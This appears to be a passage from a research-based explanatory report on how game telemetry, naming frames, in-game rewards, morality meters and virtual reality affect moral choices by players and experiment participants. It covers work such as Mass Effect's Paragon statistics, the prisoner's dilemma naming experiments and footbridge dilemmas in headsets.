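Murders were common relative to permitted kills at the start, became rarer, and then rose again in the last third of the test. But only 334 players committed a murder in the final two weeks, or 0.4% of everyone who took part. Many players had left by then, but at least 3,150 stayed until the end, so at most 11% of those still playing committed a murder. Public chat did not become more negative, and in some channels it became slightly more cheerful.

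Kang and colleagues also compared each player's last day with her earlier days. They counted an action as unusually frequent if she did it more often than her earlier average plus two standard deviations. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions most likely to become unusually frequent on the last day for people who quit before the end of the test, but 48th for those who stayed until the world was erased. The people who stayed sent more mail, formed more groups and exchanged more items. Both groups did fewer quests and spent less time improving their characters.

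Neither group had to fear penalties on its last day, so the lack of penalties cannot explain why killing jumped mainly among those who quit early. Kang and colleagues suggest that those who quit had lost their attachment to the game, while those who stayed felt some loyalty to it. They also note that the people who stayed were all leaving together. Players whose friends were online may have preferred saying goodbye to killing strangers. Some of those who quit may also have been angry, perhaps because other players had just killed them.

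The measure also has a weakness. If a player has never killed anyone, her average and standard deviation are both zero, so a single killing on her last day counts as a jump. A high ranking therefore means that many players killed a little more than usual, and some of them may have killed only once.

In the earlier formula, the coming deletion removed most of the penalties from R but left the play frame in place. Most players did not turn to murder, which counts against the idea that penalties alone make people behave well in games. But this doesn't show that they refrained for moral reasons, since they may have found murder less fun than the alternatives. A murder in the log also need not be hostile, since two friends might fight as a joke on the last night.

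### The name of the game

Researchers can also change the frame by renaming a game while keeping its rules and payoffs the same. The best-known example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American college students and Israeli pilots play several rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told some players it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game". People who knew the players, such as the pilots' instructors, predicted who would cooperate. Their predictions failed to distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the name had a far larger effect than they expected. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing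 effects* (2023), which reviews such experiments, reports that the Community name raised cooperation by 34.6 percentage points in a sample of 48.

Later experiments with the prisoner's dilemma mostly found smaller effects. Ellingsen and colleagues found a difference of 18.5 points among 448 people, and Columbus and colleagues found 10.7 points among 204. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, who compared "Community" with "Banker", found 8.9 points in the opposite direction among 52. Weighted by sample size, these four results average about 16 points in favor of the Community name. Experiments that compared a label with no label found no significant effect.

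The game's name could make people care more about each other, or it could make them expect more cooperation from the other player. Ellingsen and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, which suggests that the name changes expectations. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) supports this explanation, even though people in that experiment unexpectedly contributed more under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the players' beliefs about each other.

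In the dictator game, one person divides some money and the other has no say. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, described the same choices as either giving or taking. The wording changed behavior in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, where players don't need to guess what the other person will do. However, *Investigating Dishonesty* cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which describing a dictator game in terms of taxes did affect how people divided the money.

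The prisoner has already surrendered and Alex has all the power, so her decision is more like a dictator game. The naming experiments are therefore better evidence about online games where people have to trust each other than about mercy toward computer-controlled characters.

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* also reports a new experiment. The researchers first had 188 people divide real money with strangers, to measure how much weight each person gave to others' earnings. They then put the participants in groups of four and gave each person 20 points to keep or contribute to a common pot. They multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each contributed point earned the group 1.6 points but returned only 0.4 to the giver. The game had different names in different sessions.

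In a single round, people contributed about the same under both names, averaging 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game. But the correlation between how much people cared about others' earnings and how much they contributed was 0.64 in the Community Game and 0.21 in the Wall Street Game. In Rosenthal's display, these correlations correspond to splits of 82% to 18% and about 60% to 40%. The name therefore seems to have changed how much the choices revealed about the players, even though average contributions were similar. Much of the stronger link in the Community Game may have arisen because people who cared more about others also expected them to contribute more. When the researchers controlled for those expectations, caring about others no longer significantly predicted contributions under either name.

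Over ten further rounds, average contributions did diverge depending on the game's name. People who cared about others started by contributing 76% of their points in the Community Game and still gave 67% in the last round. In the Wall Street Game, similar people started at 49% and ended at 29%. The more self-interested players gave less over time whatever the game was called. So the name mainly affected people who already cared about others.

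### Whether a log can show the frame

Whether the play frame adds its own pull or shrinks V affects how easily a researcher can tell players apart from a log of their choices. In a game with no rewards and no play frame, two players with V = 2 and V = 0 would spare the prisoner 88% and 50% of the time. If the frame adds the same pull toward cruelty for both, with F = −1, the figures fall to 73% and 27%. Both players look crueler than they are, but a researcher can still easily tell which of them cares more. If the frame instead shrinks V to a quarter of its size, the figures are 62% and 50%. Neither player looks especially cruel, but it takes many more choices to tell them apart. The single-round results from the Wall Street Game look more like this second case.

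A frame may also affect players when nobody has labelled the game for them. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes research by Yamagishi and colleagues, who found that people cooperated more if the game reminded them of collaborative situations. A standard personality measure of concern for others could not explain this. The researchers asked about these associations only after the game, so some players may have described it in a way that fit what they had just done. Still, two people can understand the same game differently.

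Researchers can use telemetry to detect some effects of treating an act as play if they follow each player over time. They can separate first playthroughs from replays, or compare a player's last day with her earlier ones, as Kang and colleagues did. A player who picks every kind option in one playthrough and every cruel one in the next is probably exploring the story. But if a player is cruel throughout her only playthrough, researchers can't tell from the log whether she is acting a part, telling herself it's just a game, or expressing a value.

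The evidence does not support correcting every player's choices in the same direction. Cruelty is more common among people who say it's just a game, who usually play villains or who are about to quit, while some players use games to practice being better than they are. These effects can cancel out in an average, so even if players are as merciful in a game as people are outside it, treating the act as play may still have changed many individual choices. A developer could learn more by asking players at the start whether they intend to play as themselves or as someone else. Their answers could not be excuses for choices they had already made, though some players might change their minds halfway through.

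## How points, unlocks and morality meters steer players

Even a player who intends to play as herself faces in-game rewards for her choices, the term R in the earlier formula. These rewards take several forms, and each leaves a different pattern in telemetry.

### What games pay and what the log shows

The simplest rewards are money and items. In the shooter *BioShock*, the player meets girls called Little Sisters who carry ADAM, a substance that gives people superhuman powers. According to Gamepressure's *What Made BioShock Special?* (2022), there are 21 Little Sisters, and the player can either "harvest" each one, which kills her, for 160 units of ADAM or rescue her for 80. A log can record how much ADAM the player had before and after the choice. This gives a rough idea of how much the player wanted more, since someone with none left has a stronger reason to harvest than someone with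 hundreds of units to spare.

Games often reward kindness too. *You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (Lange, 2014) surveyed 1,067 players recruited through Twitter, Reddit and a games blog. Lange points out that a game may reward a selfless act, so the player gains while the character gives something up. Most respondents thought the good path was also the most rewarding one.

Some games reward choices with companions' approval. *It's a terrible choice to make but also a necessary one* (Wright and Denisova, 2024) describes two versions of this system. In *Dragon Age: Origins*, players can look up each companion's approval score in a menu. *Dragon Age: Inquisition* hides the scores and shows only messages such as "Solas greatly disapproves". A player in either game might spare a prisoner only to please a companion. Researchers could test for this by comparing her choices when that companion is present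 and absent. In *Origins* she can also raise approval with gifts, so a gift right after a choice the companion disliked suggests that she cared about the score. But she may also be fond of the companion, in which case her wish to please him reveals something about her values.

Achievements, which PlayStation calls trophies, are badges players earn for reaching certain points in a game. Each one leaves a dated record on the player's account, and developers sometimes treat these records as votes. Nate Fox, who directed *inFamous: Second Son*, said trophy data showed that 78% of players sacrificed the hero at the end of *inFamous 2*. PlayStation LifeStyle's *inFamous* quotes him as saying that "people have voted for this", so the studio made a sequel in which the hero is dead.

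A trophy shows that a player has reached an ending at least once, but not that she preferred it. Some of Lange's respondents replayed games to earn achievements they had missed or to see the results of other choices. Among those who played more than once, 63% said they were good the first time and 9% evil, while 49% said they were evil the second time and 16% good. A player who completes both endings earns both trophies, and only the dates show which came first. Softpedia's *Infamous Second Son Trophies Will Determine the Fate of the Series* also reports that Fox said the studio would look at trophy data again when planning the next game. Players who knew this could choose an ending because they wanted a particular sequel.

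Players can also save the game before a decision and reload if they dislike the result. A reader commenting on Psychology of Games says that playing the stealth game *Dishonored* without killing anyone takes a lot of saving and reloading. Suppose 60 of 100 players spare a guard, find that he raises the alarm, and half of them reload and kill him. Only 30 players would count as merciful in the final save files, although a full log would include all 60 who spared him at first. The first attempts are better evidence of values, since players did not yet know that the guard would raise the alarm, but some players may try anything first because they know they can undo it.

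In Lange's survey, 82% of respondents said story was their main motivation in games with moral choices, ahead of achievements or other advantages. But new scenes are in-game rewards too, so rewards may still matter to these players.

### How Mass Effect rewarded consistency

The science-fiction trilogy *Mass Effect* gives Paragon points for compassionate or heroic acts and Renegade points for ruthless ones. Each type had its own score, so an occasional kind act did not damage a ruthless reputation, according to hotgameznews' *It turns out 9 out of 10 Mass Effect players were Paragon* (2020). But certain dialogue options required enough points of one type, so players who mixed the two could miss them. One of Lange's respondents complained that taking the middle ground meant losing the choices that led to the best outcome. *Mass Effect 3* changed this by letting both types of points count toward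 a single reputation meter, according to entergamingxp (2020).

Under the original system, the reward for a kind choice depended on what the player had done before. Suppose an important dialogue option requires 80 Paragon points. A player with 75 has a strong reason to make the next Paragon choice. A player who already has 80 needs no more points for that scene, and one with 10 may have given up on the option. Twenty kind choices in a row may therefore reflect a single early decision to follow the Paragon path. If the log includes the running score, researchers can check whether players become less consistent once they unlock what they wanted.

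Researchers need to know which options each player had. CBR's *Mass Effect Fans Are Making Mostly the Same Game Choices* mentions players whose scores were too low to settle a quarrel between two crew members. If the log records only what such a player picked, it may look as if she rejected a peaceful solution that the game never offered her.

The best-known statistic about the series comes from John Ebenger, a former cinematic designer at its developer, BioWare. On February 19, 2020, he tweeted, "Something like 92% of Mass Effect players were Paragon" (GameSpot, *Mass Effect Dev Reveals Most Players Refused To Be The Bad Guy*). He did not say which game he meant or how he counted. In replies to fans, he said the figure might date from close to release, when many players had not yet started a second playthrough (KitGuru, *Over 90 percent of Mass Effect players chose the Paragon path*).

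BioWare's own statistics for *Mass Effect 3*, published in 2013, show a much smaller majority, with 64.5% Paragon and 35.5% Renegade, according to GamingBolt. Petitte reports in *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers* that the same release also gave a figure of 92%, but for the share of players who cured the genophage, a biological weapon that keeps an alien species from having children. Ebenger may have misremembered what the number referred to.

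The two figures could also both be right if one counts choices and the other counts players. Suppose every player makes 21 choices and has a 65% chance of taking the Paragon option each time. About 92% of players would then finish with more Paragon choices than Renegade ones. Most players can therefore be counted as "good" even if everyone makes the ruthless choice about a third of the time.

After BioWare rereleased the trilogy as *Mass Effect: Legendary Edition*, it published new statistics showing that only 4% of players let their companion Tali be exiled by her people. But Windows Central's *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies at heart* explains that players could save her and earn her loyalty by giving a Paragon speech, giving a Renegade speech or rallying the crowd. Kind players and players who just wanted a loyal crew member therefore both had reason to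 save her. In another scene, about two-thirds of players punched a reporter for doing her job, according to CBR. Because the game scores Paragon and Renegade points separately, a mostly kind player could throw that punch without losing any Paragon points.

### An experiment with morality meters

*Mass Effect*'s scores are a morality meter, like Karma in *Fallout 3*. Critics say such meters turn morality into a number to maximize. For example, a *Fallout 3* player can make up for mass murder by giving enough water to beggars. Andrew Weaver, who ran the *Fallout 3* study described earlier, told Popular Science that choosing in order to shift a meter is more of "a technical decision to move the gauge" than a moral one.

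To test what meters do, researchers at Macquarie University in Australia built their own game. Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023), in *The Great Fire*, describe it as a visual novel, a game that consists mostly of text and pictures. The player is Frankie, an usher at a country cinema in the 1940s who has to deal with a murderous villain named Harry. After a practice decision about a free sausage, there are seven choices:

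- **Clear moral choices:** whether to take money from a sleeping man called Mick, kick a harmless dog, trip a man called Andy to rob him, and shoot Harry after his capture or hand him over to the police.
- **Sacrificial dilemmas:** whether to pull a lever that kills one child to save three, and whether to kick a chair from under Frankie's boss, hanging him to save three strangers.
- **A coin toss:** heads or tails.

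When the meter is on, each option carries a label of "+15 Good" or "+15 Evil". The labels match most people's intuitions in one version and are reversed in another, so that kicking the dog counts as good. Because the team controls the labels, it can change the reward without changing the story, which researchers who study commercial games usually cannot do.

The main experiment compared three versions of the meter with a version of the game without one. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality*, players generally ignored the meter when the right choice was clear, but it could influence them when the choice was morally ambiguous. The reversed meter had less influence than one that mostly agreed with players' intuitions. An earlier report from the same project found that players who saw the intuitive labels made more intuitive choices overall than those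 who saw the reversed ones (n = 89, p < 0.001). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value does not measure its size.

Another 42 students played without a meter. Most chose the intuitive option in every case except the hanging, where they were evenly split. A small push also has the most visible effect when players are evenly split. In the earlier formula, adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to 62% but a 90% chance only to 94%. If the label points the other way, the 90% falls to 85%. An experiment with a few dozen players in each group could easily miss a five-point change, so the meter may influence clear choices too, even if players seem to ignore it.

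The weaker effect of the reversed meter suggests that players were not just collecting points. Both meters offered 15 points for a "good" choice, so a player who cared only about her score should have followed them equally. Ryan and colleagues think that players facing an ambiguous decision treated the meter as advice if its earlier ratings had matched their own judgments. Even players who distrusted the meter tended to follow it when nothing else was at stake.

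Players can also treat other players' choices as advice. When the team labeled each option with the percentage of earlier players who had picked it, people tended to choose the more popular option in ambiguous cases. In a game that shows these figures before a decision, the first few thousand players influence later ones, so a large majority may partly reflect an early lead.

Ryan told the university's news service that about 10% of players stole regardless of the label. The service's article describes them as people who "will do anything to win", but their choice to steal does not alone show that.

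### What players said about the meter

For *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (2022), Formosa, Ryan and colleagues interviewed students alone or in small groups after 12 had played with the intuitive meter and 13 with the reversed one. Of the comments about the meter, 47% expressed indifference to it or rejected it. One student said it was just decoration. Another said that an option labeled evil might be evil for Kant, but that he was a consequentialist and would do what he believed was right.

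The other comments varied by version. With the intuitive meter, 33% of comments described it as a moral guide and 19% as a score. With the reversed meter, 12% described it as a guide and 42% as a score. Because these are shares of comments rather than players, a few talkative students could have affected them greatly.

Students who treated the meter as a score did not all try to maximize it. Some wanted to stay neutral, one was happy to be slightly above neutral, and another wanted to see what happened at the evil end. At least one student with the reversed meter picked every option labeled good, including kicking the dog. Researchers could detect some of these strategies from a log that records the meter's position before each choice. For example, a player trying to stay neutral will tend to be kind when her score is below zero and cruel when it is above.

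Students stole for many different reasons. One took Mick's money because the story might otherwise be boring, and another argued that Mick shouldn't have gone to sleep with his money out. Someone else was saving up in the game, where Frankie hopes to visit his or her mother. Several were willing to trip and rob Andy, whom they disliked or knew to be rich. Others left Mick alone because they felt sorry for him, although robbing him required no violence.

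Overall, 39% of the reasons students gave for their choices were moral, 24% were emotional and only 11% were self-interested. But the researchers asked early in each interview whether the students had been trying to make "good" ethical choices, which may have encouraged moral answers. Formosa and colleagues also warn that people may invent reasons after the fact.

### Separating a reward from a value

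A large reward can make people with opposite values behave alike. Suppose Maya and Leo play a game where they can spare or kill a prisoner. Maya cares about him, so V = 2. Leo would enjoy killing him, so V = −2. They want points equally, and every 10 extra points for sparing him raises their log-odds of doing so by 1. For simplicity, assume F is zero for both. If the game gives 60 points more for sparing him than for killing him, R = 6. Maya's log-odds are then 8 and Leo's are 4, so both spare him at least 98% of the time.

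Changing the reward makes the difference visible:

| Difference in pay | Maya spares him | Leo spares him |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing pays 60 points more | over 99% | 98% |
| Sparing pays 20 points more | 98% | 50% |
| Both pay the same | 88% | 12% |
| Killing pays 20 points more | 50% | 2% |
| Killing pays 60 points more | 2% | under 1% |

Scenes with small rewards or none are the most informative, because when one choice earns far more points, both players take it. Maya is undecided when killing the prisoner earns 20 points more, and Leo when sparing him does, so one could say that Maya would give up 20 points to save the prisoner and Leo would give up 20 to kill him.

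But the number of points needed to sway players is a misleading measure of their values if some want points more than others. Suppose Kim cares about the prisoner a quarter as much as Maya does (V = 0.5) but finds points boring, so it takes 100 points to change her log-odds by 1. When killing him earns 60 more points, Kim still spares him almost half the time, while Maya almost never does. Someone who saw only that scene would conclude that Kim was kinder.

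Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing scenes with different rewards. Maya's log-odds fall from 2 to 0 when killing earns 20 more points, so each point lowers them by 0.1. The same increase lowers Kim's log-odds only from 0.5 to 0.3, or 0.01 per point. Once researchers know how much each player wants points, they can subtract R. This leaves V + F, because changing the reward does not remove the effect of treating the act as play.

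To do this in a real game, a developer would have to assign the rewards at random. If the designers put the largest bounties on the most hateful characters, players will kill those characters more often for both the bounty and the hatred, and researchers won't be able to separate the two effects from the log. A player also normally meets each story scene only once, so estimating one player's V would take many similar scenes. With one scene and thousands of players, researchers could still estimate how much an average player cares. They would also have to watch for players who treat a bounty as a hint about what they are supposed to do, as some did with the morality meter.

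### When giving up a reward is strong evidence

In the model, sparing someone is stronger evidence that a player cares about him when it means giving up a reward, but it doesn't settle the question. Suppose half of all players resemble Maya (V = 2), the other half don't care about the prisoner at all (V = 0), and everyone wants points equally. If sparing him earns 20 points more than killing him, a player who spares him has only a 53% chance of being one of those who care. The chance is 64% if both choices earn the same, and 81% if killing him earns 20 points more.

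This holds only if she knew what she was giving up, wanted it, and didn't expect to get it back. The Little Sisters in *BioShock* are a disputed case. *Choice and Freedom in Bioshock* (2007) emphasizes that the supply of ADAM is limited and that nothing else gives the player genetic powers, so giving some up looks like a sacrifice. But players who keep rescuing the girls later receive gifts of ADAM. A text from the University of Warwick argues that these gifts make up for the loss, which makes the choice redundant. Game designer Clint Hocking disagreed on his blog, Click Nothing (2007), writing that rescuing the girls is not in the player's net interest even over time.

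Their disagreement matters less for a first playthrough if the player doesn't know that gifts are coming. The relevant reward is the one she expected when she made the choice, not the one she eventually received. A player who has read a guide, or has already received one gift, may be rescuing to get more gifts later. Her first rescue is therefore better evidence of her values than her tenth, although it is still only one choice.

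Giving up a reward also reveals little about players' values if they never wanted it. One of Lange's respondents said that evil characters in the role-playing game *Fable* make far more money, yet the game's designer, Peter Molyneux, claimed that only 10% of players took the evil path. This may show that most players put kindness ahead of wealth, or only that they had nothing they wanted to buy. Researchers could find out by checking how hard the same players work for money when nobody gets hurt.

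Some game rewards matter outside the game because they save the player time. A reader of Psychology of Games describes a choice in the role-playing game *LISA* between letting a companion die and losing all of one's items. The companion is not much use and is much easier to replace than the items, and without the items the next boss might take two hours to beat. Those two hours are a real sacrifice for someone who finds the fight tedious, but not for someone who enjoys a challenge.

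Other players give up the rest of the game. In Lange's survey, 43% said they had refused to commit an act in a game because it was too vile, and several named a torture scene in *Grand Theft Auto V* that players must complete to continue the story. Someone who quits there for good gives up every later reward in the story, but in the log she looks the same as a player who quit out of boredom.

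## What virtual reality changes in trolley and driving dilemmas

Trolley experiments in virtual reality usually don't reward either option, which removes the in-game reward term R from the earlier formula. But participants know that the people on the tracks are computer graphics, so the play frame may still affect their choices, and the equipment could too.

### Why researchers use virtual reality

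Researchers cannot put people beside a real runaway trolley, and what people write on a questionnaire may differ from what they would do there. Virtual reality is a compromise in which participants see the scene around them and have to act while the trolley is coming. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers, 26 of which report experiments. Most of the researchers justified the method as closer to real life than text. Virtual reality also lets researchers change one detail at a time, such as a victim's age, and record heart rate, sweating and eye movements while people decide.

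Much of this argument depends on presence, the feeling of physically being in the place the equipment shows. Someone who steps back from the edge of a virtual platform feels present, even though she knows she is on a laboratory floor. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022) distinguish presence from plausibility, which is how believable the events are. A participant may feel that she is on a bridge and still doubt that one man's body could stop a train.

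Studies use equipment ranging from headsets to ordinary monitors. In an early pilot by Pan and Slater, a gunman attacks visitors in an art gallery, and moving a lift saves five people but endangers one. Pucci and Gagliardi report that when participants had to act to save the five, 89% did so in a scene projected around them and 67% on a desktop screen. Only 36 people took part in the virtual scenes, too few to show that immersion caused the difference.

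### Switching the trolley

Navarrete and colleagues (2012) put 293 people in a three-dimensional version of the trolley case. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, 90.5% of those who had to pull a lever to save five people did so. For other participants, the trolley was already heading for one person instead of five, and 88.5% of them left the lever alone. Earlier surveys had found similar rates, which suggested that people act much as they judge, though the surveys questioned different people, so the match reveals little about individuals.

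In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas* (2014), Patil, Cogoni and colleagues gave the same people text and virtual reality versions of four dilemmas, on average 102 days apart. In each dilemma, participants could sacrifice one person to save two or five. In the text session, they said whether the sacrifice was appropriate. In the virtual session, which used a desktop monitor, they had ten seconds to press a button and then watched the result, including the bodies. The 34 people included in the analysis made the utilitarian choice an average of 76% of the time in text and 95% of the time in virtual reality.

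The gap between text and virtual reality depended on which version came first. Eleven of the 19 people who started with text made more utilitarian choices in virtual reality than in text, compared with only 4 of the 15 who started with virtual reality. Patil and colleagues suggest that people wanted to be consistent with a vivid earlier experience but did not feel bound by answers they had given to a dry description. Only 3 of 33 participants refused the sacrifice in their first virtual dilemma, compared with 10 of 33 in their first text dilemma. Because the difference was present from the first scene, the gore does not explain the higher utilitarian rate in virtual reality.

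Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Would you do it?*, also compared virtual reality with paper, using five trolley scenarios. Pucci and Gagliardi report utilitarian rates of 82% and 76.7%. The paper's two experiments had only 60 participants in total, so a gap of about five points could easily be due to chance. The other experiment, about whether to torture a terrorist to find hidden bombs, produced a bigger change. Participants in virtual reality used more physical torture and fewer psychological tactics when the terrorist was plotting another attack. Pucci and Gagliardi call this behavior vindictive, so virtual reality may do more than make people choose by the number of lives saved.

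People's choices in the trolley case, like those in the alien queen scene in *Mass Effect*, are too similar to distinguish one person from another. In Patil and colleagues' experiment, 17 of the 18 people who were equally utilitarian in both versions chose to save the larger group every time.

### Pushing someone off the footbridge

People disagree more about the footbridge dilemma, and the gap between responses to text and behaviour in virtual reality is much larger. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 40 students to read the dilemma or experience it in a headset. Four of the 20 readers (20%) judged it morally acceptable to push the man, and two (10%) said they would do it. The other 20 students stood on a virtual bridge with the man in front of them and had ten seconds to push him with a joystick, and 14 (70%) did. In a second experiment with 60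 members of the public, 63% pushed in virtual reality, while 10% of the readers judged pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it.

Francis and colleagues checked several other explanations. Gaming experience did not predict who pushed, and people who answered text dilemmas with a joystick gave much the same answers as those who used a keyboard. Most of those who pushed did so before the people on the tracks began shouting for help. But a voice told headset users that they could push the man "if you want to save the people", without mentioning that he would die, while the text mentioned both his death and the five lives saved.

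In the second experiment, the headset users also scored much higher on psychopathic traits than the other group. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because the scores did not predict who pushed, and the groups in the first experiment had the same average score for the callous side of psychopathy.

*Killing for the greater good* (McDonald, Defever and Navarrete, 2017) tested 222 students in a scene where they could save five people by reaching out and pushing a man with their own hand. While 93% pulled the switch in the trolley case, 52% pushed the man. Only 12% of people in an earlier survey cited in the paper judged the push permissible. In another scene, pushing the man would save nobody, because the five were on a different track. The researchers left people who killed needlessly out of later analyses, which makes it less likely that the rest pushed just to see what would happen.

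Maćkiewicz, Wodowski and Andrusiewicz (2023) tested whether the movement matters by comparing a push with a gesture that had the same effect. The movement made little difference in virtual reality, where 53% of participants sacrificed the woman on the bridge by pushing her and 55% did so by gesture, according to Pucci and Gagliardi. Among people who read the dilemma, 18% said they would push her and 27% said they would use the gesture. In a second experiment, entirely in virtual reality, the rate was 64% for both movements.

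An experiment by Liu, Dai and Cao (2025) seems to contradict these results. Pucci and Gagliardi write that its participants were "less prone" to utilitarian decisions in footbridge-type dilemmas in virtual reality. This could mean that virtual reality made people less willing to push than text did, or only that people in virtual reality were less willing to push than to pull a switch.

The averages in the review favor the second reading. Participants made utilitarian choices 36% of the time in virtual reality, compared with 18% in text, and 36% of the time in trolley-type dilemmas, compared with 17% in footbridge-type ones. If each combination of medium and dilemma had equal weight in these averages, virtual reality could have reduced pushing only if people who read the dilemmas had approved of pushing more often than of pulling a switch, which would reverse the usual pattern.

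In *Physical presence during moral action in immersive virtual reality* (2021), Terbeck and colleagues asked 107 people to explain their choices. In virtual reality, 43% pushed the man, while 31% chose to push him on paper, a gap that could be due to chance. But people who read the dilemma more often mentioned abstract principles or consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law, while headset users more often mentioned the people in the scene. Seeing the victims may have made headset users care about them more, which would increase the value term V. Or headset users may have ignored the law because pushing a virtual man has no legal consequences, which would be an effect of the play frame.

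### Is it the medium or the question?

Many of these comparisons change both the medium and the question, because readers say whether an act is acceptable while headset users decide whether to do it. People can do what they think is wrong, so the gap between 20% and 70% in the first footbridge experiment could come from the headset, from the difference between judging and acting, or from both. Asking readers "Would you do it?" is closer to the choice headset users face, and only 10% said yes. But predicting what one would do in an emergency still differs from acting within ten seconds.

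Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Moral Actions*, partly separated the effect of acting from the effect of a virtual scene. They gave 40 students 15 written dilemmas that involved physical force. Half of the students answered questions, and the other half pushed a robotic arm that resisted as if they were touching something soft. On average, students judged the harm acceptable in 33% of the dilemmas, said they would do it in 41%, and did it with the arm in 54%. The students who used the arm read ordinary text and saw no victims, although Pucci and Gagliardi count this as a virtual reality experiment. Acting may therefore increase utilitarian choices even without a virtual scene, but the difference between 41% and 54% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

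In a second experiment, 56% of headset users still pushed when doing so meant touching a lifelike sculpture of a person. So the high rates of pushing in virtual reality don't seem to arise only because a joystick feels nothing like a human body.

A clearer test would add a group who watch the footbridge scene in a headset and only judge whether pushing is acceptable. If most of them approved, virtual reality itself would explain much of the gap, but if only about 20% did, having to act would be the more likely explanation.

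Virtual reality may also make it easier to believe that the push will work. McDonald and colleagues had participants practice stopping the railcar by pushing barrels off the platform. Someone reading about the footbridge has to trust that a man's body would stop it. In Carron and colleagues' written dilemmas, people were more inclined to choose the utilitarian act when it was plausible, but setting a dilemma in the Covid-19 pandemic made no difference. A headset user might therefore push because she is more confident of saving the five, even if she values their lives no more than a reader does.

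McDonald and colleagues suggest that participants may also act because they came to the laboratory to take part in something, and standing still on a bridge may feel like failing to do what the experimenter expects. A game designer would face the same problem, since players may press a button simply because it is there. McDonald and colleagues also consider whether participants see digital figures as less than human.

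### What emotional arousal shows

Two theories predict different effects of virtual reality on choices in these dilemmas. In Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, a quick emotional reaction opposes harming someone, while slower reasoning favors saving more people. If virtual reality makes the scene more upsetting, people should make fewer utilitarian choices. Fiery Cushman argues that people attach emotional value both to actions, such as pushing, and to outcomes, such as five deaths. Seeing the five people on the tracks could therefore make inaction feel worse and lead to more utilitarian choices.

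Two studies of arousal and utilitarian choices appear to conflict, but they made different comparisons. Navarrete and colleagues compared participants who were all in virtual reality and found that those with higher arousal made fewer utilitarian choices, as Greene would expect. Patil and colleagues compared virtual reality with text and found that virtual reality produced both more arousal, measured by skin conductance, and more utilitarian choices.

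People could be more aroused and make more utilitarian choices in virtual reality than in text, even if the most aroused people in virtual reality were the ones who refused. Suppose that arousal averages 2 out of 10 when people read a dilemma and 6 when they see it in virtual reality, where 95% make the utilitarian choice. The 5% who refuse could average 8 and everyone else 5.9. Patil and colleagues could not check whether those who refused were more aroused, because participants refused in only 5% of the virtual dilemmas. Their measurements in virtual reality also included eight seconds of watching the consequences, which the text version did not show.

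Later experiments give little support to the idea that arousal decides the choice. McDonald and colleagues found more arousal in the footbridge case than in the trolley case, but arousal did not significantly explain the lower rate of utilitarian choices in the footbridge case. In Francis and colleagues' experiments, heart rate rose by about five beats per minute during the virtual dilemma but did not predict who pushed. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a comparison in which paramedics and fire commanders had smaller rises in heart rate and felt less regret than people without such training, but pushed about as often.

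Cushman's account has problems too. In their second experiment, Maćkiewicz and colleagues made the harm from doing nothing easier to see and hear, but participants' choices did not change significantly. It is still unclear why people push more often in virtual reality.

### Driving dilemmas and the value of a life

In driving experiments, participants decide whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable. Sütfeld and colleagues (2017) seated 105 people in a virtual car and made them choose which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles could be objects, animals or people. As Pucci and Gagliardi explain, the researchers wanted to know whether a value-of-life model could predict the choices. Such a model gives each potential victim a number and predicts that drivers will spare the one with the higher number.

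Invented values show how this works. Let a dog have a value of 1, an adult 4 and a child 5. Suppose that the log-odds of sparing one instead of another equal the difference between their values, and that time pressure halves the effect of every difference:

| Drivers must choose between | Difference in value | Spare the first, with time to think | Spare the first, under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
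| A child and an adult | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| An adult and a dog | 3 | 95% | 82% |
| A child and a dog | 4 | 98% | 88% |

The model is testable because the first two rows determine the third. If drivers spared the child over the dog only 80% of the time when they had time to think, one number per obstacle would not be enough to describe their choices. Sütfeld and colleagues found that one number per obstacle described people's choices well, especially when they had more time, and that choices were less consistent under time pressure. In the last column, the drivers' values are the same as before, but someone who ignored the time pressure would conclude that they cared less about the difference between a person and a dog.

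Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) tested 189 people in similar scenes with groups of different sizes and ages. Participants generally saved the larger group and preferred younger people to older ones, even if that meant driving onto a sidewalk. They were more willing to sacrifice themselves when doing so would save at least five others. Taken literally, this would mean that a typical driver values her own life as much as the lives of four or five strangers.

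The rate of self-sacrifice deserves the least trust, because a virtual death doesn't harm the driver. In an experiment by Frison and colleagues, participants refused to kill others in slightly more than half of the scenarios, even when they were certain to die themselves. But in another experiment, with 15 people, nobody chose self-sacrifice. People who sacrifice themselves in a simulator may do so because it is an easy way to be heroic.

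Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) also tested how much the medium matters in driving dilemmas. In two experiments with 85 and 93 people, they varied whether participants saw text or a natural-looking scene, whether they used a desktop screen or a headset, and how long they had to decide. Pucci and Gagliardi report that preferences were largely stable across text and virtual reality, with participants sparing younger people over older ones and women over men. This supports the use of simpler formats, such as the online Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars. The results may differ from those for the footbridge because drivers only choose which person to hit, while someone on the footbridge has to decide whether to attack a man who is otherwise safe.

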